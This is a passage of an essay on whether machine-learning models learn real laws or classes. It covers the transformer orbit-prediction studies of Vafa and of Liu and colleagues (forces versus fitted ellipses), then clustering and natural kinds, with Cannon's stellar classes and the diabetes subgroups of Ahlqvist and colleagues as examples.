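distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different squares)

The next move the transformer rated most likely was always legal, but its rescaled scores were 0.48 and 0.68, where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect.

A model might learn only enough about the structure of its data for the task it is trained on. In the board game Othello, different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and models trained to predict moves tended to treat such boards alike. When researchers trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

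However, the probe doesn't capture everything useful that a model has learned. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at respecting the state, and worse at distinguishing states. Yet when both had to learn which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

### A different law for every sample

On orbits, the transformer also did poorly on the probe. It gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then tested it on gravity directly. They fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force on a planet, using about 10,000 simulated solar systems. Next they ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five random samples. They got five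 different formulas:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance at all. The important finding is that the formulas are wrong and differ from one another. They don't show that the transformer contains these equations, because the search program has to return a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

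As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts the force on a planet from the two most similar examples. The same search program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the search program did not cause the failure.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and so can't be worked out from its positions, which may have made the transformer's task harder. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula was then F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ, which correctly makes the force weaker at greater distances but is still wrong.

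### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the model failed to get from predicting orbits to the law behind them because of choices people had made in building it. Without that finding, the result would suggest that transformers can't make this step.

The first was how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. It had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it never fully did. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the numbers the model used to represent the bins, they got an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

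Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own models ordinary continuous coordinates. But when a model predicts an orbit step by step, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. They solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

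These changes still didn't produce a model that relied on forces. That depended on how many past positions the model could see. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and the force determines how its velocity will change. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the acceleration is 1 towards the sun, and that Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). With no force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

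With a hundred past positions, there is another way to make the prediction. The model can fit an ellipse to the positions and continue along it, without calculating any force. Liu and colleagues looked inside models of both kinds for numbers that tracked the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
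| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models given more positions as input also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than working from the last two.

In this experiment, the model that predicted better represented the force less precisely. Someone who chose between the models by their scores on a held-out test would have picked the one with the ellipses. The orbits were the same and only the number of visible positions changed, so the data alone did not determine which description a model learned. People set that number to 2 because they already knew the form of Newton's equations.

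The claim that the short-context model learned Newton's mechanics needs two qualifications. First, finding the force among a model's internal numbers doesn't prove that the model uses it, just as a tissue model can record which hospital a sample came from without needing that information. Vafa's probe is better here because it tests what a model does with a new task. Second, Liu's sun always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A model could learn the pull at every point around this sun without learning how a heavier sun would change it, which Newton's law also covers.

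### What Kepler found

The model that fitted ellipses may have found real structure, even though Liu and colleagues contrast curve-fitters with physicists. Kepler also fitted ellipses without knowing the mechanism behind them, and almost everyone credits him with a discovery. If finding a regularity without its mechanism were mere pattern matching, his laws of planetary motion would be too.

By Dennett's test, the ellipses are as real as the forces. In Liu's simulation, Kepler's description specifies an orbit with four numbers: the ellipse's size, its elongation, its orientation and the planet's starting point on it. Newton's description also uses four, two for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. Either way, a rule and four numbers replace a list of a hundred positions. Neither description has any exceptions, because there is only one planet and nothing but the sun pulls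 on it. Vafa's simulations also left out the pull of one planet on another. Ellipses describe such data perfectly, so nothing in the data would lead a model trained on it to learn forces instead.

Newton's description is better because it applies to more than these orbits. Planets pull on one another and stray slightly from their ellipses. These deviations are noise in Kepler's description, but Newton's law predicts them, much as Brown found a pattern in what Jones ignored. In the 1840s, astronomers used the law to calculate where an unknown planet should be from unexplained deviations in Uranus's orbit, and found Neptune close to that position. The law also covers comets, tides and falling stones.

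Kepler discovered a regularity in how planets move, and Newton discovered a mechanism that explains it. A model that learned ellipses from raw positions could in principle match Kepler's discovery without matching Newton's.

But Kepler did more than fit a curve. His earlier theory of Mars matched Tycho Brahe's observations to within 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He rejected it because he knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, and he eventually gave up the assumption that planets move in circles. He then stated the new law so that others could test it. Liu's model did not output a law, and the researchers found ellipses in it by searching its internal numbers for quantities they already had in mind. If nobody had known about ellipses, the model would have predicted the orbits just as well, but nobody would have learned Kepler's law from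 it.

### Small models and known laws

Critics can fairly object that these models are small, were trained only on simulated orbits, and were tested for laws that physicists have known for centuries. A transformer with 109 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Its failure is poor evidence about what larger models can learn, particularly since Liu and colleagues got different results by changing how the model received its data.

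Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of those times, then asked for its size at the other times. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. These models are also well behind the best ones now available, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

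The objection is much weaker against the conclusion that accuracy doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. One clear counterexample, even from a small model, refutes the idea that a sufficiently accurate model must have learned the underlying law. Larger models may learn such laws more often, but someone would have to test whether they do.

The point about known laws is harder to answer. Vafa's probe requires researchers to specify the mechanism they are testing for, and Liu's method requires them to know which quantities to look for, as both teams acknowledge. If a model had found a correct law that nobody knew, these methods would show only that it had not learned the expected one. Dennett's view makes this a serious possibility, because the same data can contain several real patterns. A protein model might rely on a folding principle that no biologist has thought of, and it would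 then fail a test for the known principles.

Researchers who don't know the underlying law can still change the conditions and see how the classifier's verdicts respond. Wood could remove the prism without a theory of N-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues could have swapped the side markers without knowing how COVID-19 affects the lungs. To test a model of orbits, researchers could add a second large planet. A model that had learned only ellipses would keep predicting them as the two planets passed close to each other, and even a researcher who didn't know Newton's law of gravitation could tell from its errors that it had missed something.

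## Sorting into given classes and finding new ones

A model's errors can show that it has missed something, but only if someone knows the right answers. When a model produces the classes itself, there may be no right answers to compare them with. Nearly all the classifiers in the earlier sections sorted cases into classes that people had already settled, such as species, sexes and diseases. Chick sexers do the same. Perhaps scientists differ from both in being able to make a better set of classes.

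### What makes a class worth keeping

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine asked why some classes support predictions and others don't. People start with an inborn sense of what resembles what, and Quine argued that science gradually replaces it with better standards. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists who classify by ancestry group it with the kangaroo. That grouping also supports more predictions, for example about how the animal raises its young.

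Another American philosopher, Richard Boyd, later explained why such classes work. He thought that certain properties of a natural kind tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Swans have long necks, webbed feet and much else in common because they share ancestors and breed with one another. No single property is essential, so a bird with a short neck can still be a swan.

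If Boyd is right, researchers can test a proposed class. The same class should turn up in new samples, because the mechanism that holds its properties together operates there too. Its members should share properties that nobody used to define it. And researchers should eventually be able to find the mechanism.

Replication is the easiest of these tests to pass. Every hospital has patients whose surnames begin with M, but that class predicts almost nothing about their health. The other tests require more than Dennett's criteria for a real pattern, which even the lettering a hospital puts on its X-rays could meet.

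### Letters for the stars

A prism spreads a star's light into a spectrum crossed by dark lines, which differ from star to star. In 1890 the Harvard College Observatory published a catalogue in which Williamina Fleming had sorted more than 10,000 stars into classes lettered A to Q, largely by the strength of their hydrogen lines. Her colleague Annie Jump Cannon found that the other lines changed much more smoothly from class to class if she dropped most of the letters and put the rest in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M. Cannon classified about 350,000 stars by eye over her career, at up to three a minute.

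Cannon had no theory of why this order worked. Many astronomers suspected that it reflected temperature, since O stars are blue and M stars are red, but the different lines could also have meant that the stars had different ingredients. Cecilia Payne's 1925 doctoral thesis largely settled the matter by using physicist Meghnad Saha's recent theory of how heat affects atoms to work out temperatures for the Harvard classes.

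Hydrogen shows why this was hard to see from the lines alone. Its visible lines come from atoms whose electron is in the second-lowest energy level. For every atom in the lowest level, the number in the second is

4 × exp(−118,400 ÷ T)

where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 5,800 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the sun's surface, that is about one atom in 180 million. At 10,000 kelvin it is one in 35,000, and the lines are far stronger. In the hottest stars most hydrogen atoms have lost their electron altogether, so the lines fade again. Two stars with equally strong hydrogen lines can therefore have very different temperatures, and Fleming's order put such stars close together.

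Fleming and Cannon discovered new facts about individual stars. Cannon also discovered a regularity, that the spectra form a single sequence. Payne discovered the mechanism behind this sequence. Her figures also implied a new fact, that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. A senior astronomer persuaded her that this was impossible, and she wrote that the result was "almost certainly not real". He accepted the finding within four years.

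By 1913, astronomers had found that a star's class was related to its true brightness, which Cannon had not used to define the classes. Her scheme had therefore passed the tests of replication and new predictions while the cause of the classes was still in doubt. She had improved the classes by looking for resemblances, without the explanation that Payne later supplied.

The discovery in Cannon's classification was the sequence. The temperature of stars varies continuously, so there are no natural gaps between the classes, and boundaries such as the one between F and G stars are conventions.

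### Grouping without labels

In clustering, a computer groups cases that nobody has labelled. The most common method, k-means, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose five patients are 30, 34, 50, 62 and 66 years old.

1. Choose the number of groups, k. Here k is 2.
2. Pick a starting centre for each group, say 30 and 34.
3. Put each patient in the group with the nearest centre. The first group contains only the 30-year-old, and the second contains everyone else.
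4. Move each centre to the average of its group. The centres are now 30 and 53.
5. Repeat the last two steps until nobody changes group. The 34-year-old is now nearer to 30 than to 53, so she moves, and the centres become 32 and about 59. After that nothing changes.

The starting centres can affect the result, so researchers usually run the method many times and keep the tightest groups.

With more than one measurement, the result also depends on the units. Suppose two patients are aged 40 and two are aged 60, and in each pair one has a body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height) of 24 and the other has 38. If age is in years, patients of the same age are 14 apart and patients of the same BMI are 20 apart, so the tightest two groups are the younger and the older patients. If age is in decades, patients of the same BMI are only 2 apart, so the tightest two groups are the thinner and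 the heavier patients.

Researchers often avoid this by standardising, or rescaling every measurement to have the same spread. Here that makes the two groupings equally good. But researchers who standardise are also deciding that a typical difference in age should count exactly as much as a typical difference in BMI. Leaving BMI out would make the grouping by age better, and asking for four groups would put each patient in a group of one. The ugly duckling theorem implies that somebody has to decide which properties matter.

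K-means also returns groups when the data has none. If the ages of a town's adults are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and someone asks for three groups, the boundaries will fall at 40 and 60. They will fall there in any other town with the same age spread, so the groups will replicate very well.

### Five groups of diabetes patients

People with diabetes have too much sugar in their blood. In type 1, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Doctors classify most other patients as type 2, which covers people with very different problems. In *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018) tried to divide 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden into more specific groups.

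The researchers used six variables: age at diagnosis, BMI, long-term blood sugar, estimated insulin production, estimated insulin resistance, and whether the blood contains antibodies typical of type 1 diabetes. They chose these on the premise that people develop diabetes when they can't make enough extra insulin to compensate for obesity and insulin resistance. They standardised the measurements and clustered men and women separately.

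A method that estimates the number of groups from the data gave five, one of which contained all the patients with antibodies. Ahlqvist and colleagues then ran k-means on the other patients, with k set to 4, and got similar groups.

| Group | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Like the first group but without antibodies |
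| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI, without marked resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older at diagnosis, milder abnormalities |

The groups did well at first on the tests of replication and new predictions. Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar groups in three other sets of patients from Sweden and Finland. The groups also predicted complications, which none of the six variables measures. After adjustment for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant group were more than three times as likely as those in the age-related group to develop moderately severe kidney disease. Damage to the retina was most common in the insulin-deficient group.

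The evidence about causes was weaker. A gene variant long associated with type 2 diabetes was more common than usual in three of the four groups without antibodies, but not in the insulin-resistant group. This was the only one of 77 genetic comparisons that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote that they could not yet claim that the groups had different causes or that this was the best way to divide patients.

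### Would simpler measurements do as well?

Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, repeated the clustering on about 4,000 people in a drug trial and got groups that looked much the same. But the Swedish cluster centres assigned only 58% of the people to the same group as the trial's own centres did.

Age at diagnosis alone explained 9% of the variation in how fast patients' blood sugar worsened, and the groups explained 8%. In predicting kidney disease, the groups scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while kidney function measured at the start scored 0.90. That comparison is a little unfair because the researchers defined kidney disease as this same measurement falling below a threshold, and people who started closest to the threshold were most likely to cross it. The trial had also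 excluded people with poor kidney function. Still, once Dennis and colleagues adjusted for kidney function at the start, the groups no longer differed in their risk of kidney disease.

A model that predicted directly from sex, age, BMI and blood sugar explained 33% of the variation in how patients responded to one type of drug, while the groups explained 20%. In a second trial, choosing drugs with that model lowered blood sugar about twice as much as choosing them by group.

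A class can be real without being the best predictor, just as a star's exact temperature predicts more than its letter does. This is a reasonable defense of groups that divide up a sequence, as Cannon's do, but a weak one if the groups are meant to be separate kinds. If each group had its own mechanism, a doctor should learn most of what matters from a patient's group, and the patient's position within it should matter little. Dennis's results suggest that the position matters considerably.

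### The evidence since

*Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* reports that 22 studies had replicated the four groups without antibodies by 2023. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* that such a count can mislead, because some studies assign new patients to the nearest Swedish cluster centre, and others cluster afresh but set the number of groups to four. Neither method can reveal that there are really three groups, or none. A review they cite found that only 18 of 43 replications had left the number open, and that seven of those 18 arrived at the same four groups. Some of the other 11 lacked the insulin estimates, so their failure to find the four groups is not decisive.

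Mori and colleagues also describe a simulation of patients who did not fall into any groups. The only structure in the data was a set of correlations copied from real patients, such as a tendency for people diagnosed younger to have higher blood sugar. K-means still produced the four familiar groups. The real patients had heart disease and had lived with diabetes for nearly nine years on average, so they may not represent new patients well. But the simulation shows that replication is weak evidence for the groups, for the same reason as in the evenly spread town.

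Individual patients fit the groups loosely. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women with identical measurements except for BMI. The one with a BMI of 30.0 falls in the age-related group, and the one with 30.5 falls in the obesity-related group. In a German study, almost a quarter of patients changed group within five years. In Qatar, *Subtyping of type 2 diabetes from a large Middle Eastern biobank* (2025) compared a clustering of all patients with one of only recently diagnosed patients. Three groups kept at least 85% of their members, but the insulin-resistant group kept only 36%. That figure is imprecise because the group had 28 members.

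The insulin-resistant group is the most interesting medically and the most sensitive to the choice of variables. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) leaves out the estimates of insulin production and resistance because both are calculated from blood sugar and insulin levels, which it includes directly. Mori and colleagues report that studies seem unable to identify the insulin-resistant group without those estimates.

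The predictions have not held everywhere either. *Insulin-deficient diabetes subtype is linked to higher rates of kidney disease* (Gancheva, Padilla and colleagues, 2026) used national health surveys from Chile, in which the insulin-deficient group had the most protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage. In the later survey, members of this group were also nearly five times as likely to die during follow-up as those in the obesity-related group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, blood sugar and other ordinary risk factors. The surveys had not measured insulin, so the researchers assigned people to groups using substitutes such as waist size, and the resulting groups may not quite match the original ones.

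The autoimmune group has a known cause, but it largely overlaps with forms of diabetes that doctors already recognised. The other four seem to be useful regions of a continuous range. They capture real differences between patients, as Mori and colleagues accept, but nobody has shown that they are four separate diseases.

### Who says what a cluster means?

K-means returns a set of cluster centres and a list of each cluster's members, but it doesn't name the clusters. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose names such as "severe insulin-resistant diabetes" after looking at each cluster's averages. The philosopher Phillip Kieval sees a general problem in this naming step. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) defines "semantic opacity" as the situation in which people can translate a model's output into scientific concepts only by relying on theoretical assumptions about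 the same domain the model should give insight into. Kieval thinks it is especially likely in exploratory research, where theory gives little guidance.

He also argues that techniques for making models interpretable are badly suited to this problem. For example, anyone can follow every step of k-means and still not know what a cluster is.

In the diabetes study, theory influenced the choice of variables as well as the names of the groups. If the premise about insulin and obesity left out an important cause, the groups would be unlikely to reveal it. *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, a study of patients in Ghana, clustered the same people using two different sets of variables. One set reproduced the five Swedish groups, while the other produced four groups, including one related to malnutrition.

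But people can interpret a cluster using a theory other than the one in question. Payne interpreted Cannon's classes with atomic physics, which physicists could test in laboratories without knowing anything about stars. Evidence can also count against a cluster regardless of its name. If the "insulin-resistant" patients had turned out to have unusually healthy kidneys, researchers could have seen this whatever they assumed about insulin. Semantic opacity is therefore a good reason to look for evidence from outside the theory that shaped the clusters, and it is most serious where no such evidence exists.

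### Can a model bring in a new concept?

Some philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion. In 2020 Emanuele Ratti argued that machine learning can't change the basic concepts of molecular biology, because people need those concepts either to label the training data or to interpret the clusters. Florian Boge allowed in 2022 that deep learning might prompt radical new ideas, but where there is little theory to guide interpretation, he thought this would take the right geniuses to make sense of the output. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, finds a common argument behind both positions:

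1. Strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena.
2. If people design a model with existing concepts, it won't bring about a significant change of this kind.
3. So designing a model with existing concepts limits its capacity for strong novelty.

Champion rejects the second premise because a label can pick something out without explaining it. For example, astronomers using Cannon's letters could label a B star correctly while they still disagreed about what made it one. A model trained on such labels might well help change the theory of what those labels stand for.

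Champion disputes the first premise, arguing that new concepts are only one kind of strong novelty. A result can also be strongly novel if it overturns a confident expectation, reduces great uncertainty about which ideas are worth pursuing, or makes people aware of a truth they had never considered. One of Champion's examples, the aftershock network, is weak because, as noted earlier, researchers had already found the stress measures it supposedly revealed.

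In a better example, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict from mug shots, among other data, which defendants judges would detain before trial. A computer then generated pairs of faces that were as alike as possible except in whatever changed the prediction. People with no relevant expertise looked at the pairs and said the faces with better chances of release were "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced". Another group rated real mug shots for these features, and the ratings confirmed the link with the model's predictions. Nobody had previously proposed these features as influences on judges. The people who named them needed ordinary words for faces but no theory of how judges decide, so this also partly answers Kieval.

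Champion's last kind of novelty is learning from data without relying on a theory of how to divide up or explain the phenomenon. In a 2019 study, astronomers combined 49 measurements of each galaxy and used k-means to produce ten new classes. This was a new way to classify galaxies, but its independence from theory concerns only how the classes arose. K-means would also have produced classes from an evenly spread population, so the ten classes need the same tests as the diabetes groups.

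Champion also mostly discusses what people and machines learn together. This joint learning is enough to answer Ratti's claim that machine learning can't contribute to deep change, but it doesn't show that a model can form a new scientific concept by itself. Champion finds more tenuous the idea that a network's own categories would bring stronger novelty.

### Getting specialists to use a class

Specialists sometimes adopt classes that came from clustering. In 2000, Charles Perou and colleagues clustered breast tumours by the activity of their genes and found several types. Later studies linked the types to patients' survival, and in 2011 an international panel of cancer specialists recommended considering them when choosing treatment. The researchers had chosen which tumours and genes to use, and other researchers and doctors judged which types were worth keeping. Many now suspect that one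 of the original types, "normal-like", came from healthy tissue mixed into the samples.

Clear cases from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. Mori and colleagues write that guidelines for type 2 diabetes still mostly treat patients alike, eight years after the five groups appeared.

Eye specialists have a candidate for a new class, but so far it is a feature of scans rather than a class of patients. In *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning*, Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues (2020) analysed three-dimensional retinal scans of 1,094 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. One network compressed each column of 1,024 measurements into 20 numbers, and a second had to rebuild the column from them. The 20 numbers therefore had to capture the main patterns in the scans, which nobody had labelled.

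Several of the numbers matched signs that doctors already used, such as fluid in the retina. Retina specialists could not match one number to any sign in the literature, though it followed the pattern of the large blood vessels behind the retina. Patients with higher values of this number tended to see better (correlation 0.30). This is a promising lead, but Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that a related approach, which looks for anything unusual in a scan, still tends to find established signs and miss subtle ones.

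In all these cases people set the question and judged the answer. Cannon shared both jobs with others. Her director, Edward Pickering, had started the work of classifying the stars, and an international body of astronomers adopted her scheme in 1922.

She did notice that an existing scheme put the stars in a poor order, and she changed it, which the diabetes program couldn't have done. K-means had no access to the patients' later kidney records, so it couldn't use them to revise its groups. Researchers could give a program those records and have it compare rival groupings by how well they predict kidney disease in new patients. But they or the program would first have to decide whether kidney disease should count for more than blindness or early death, and a different choice could favour different groups.
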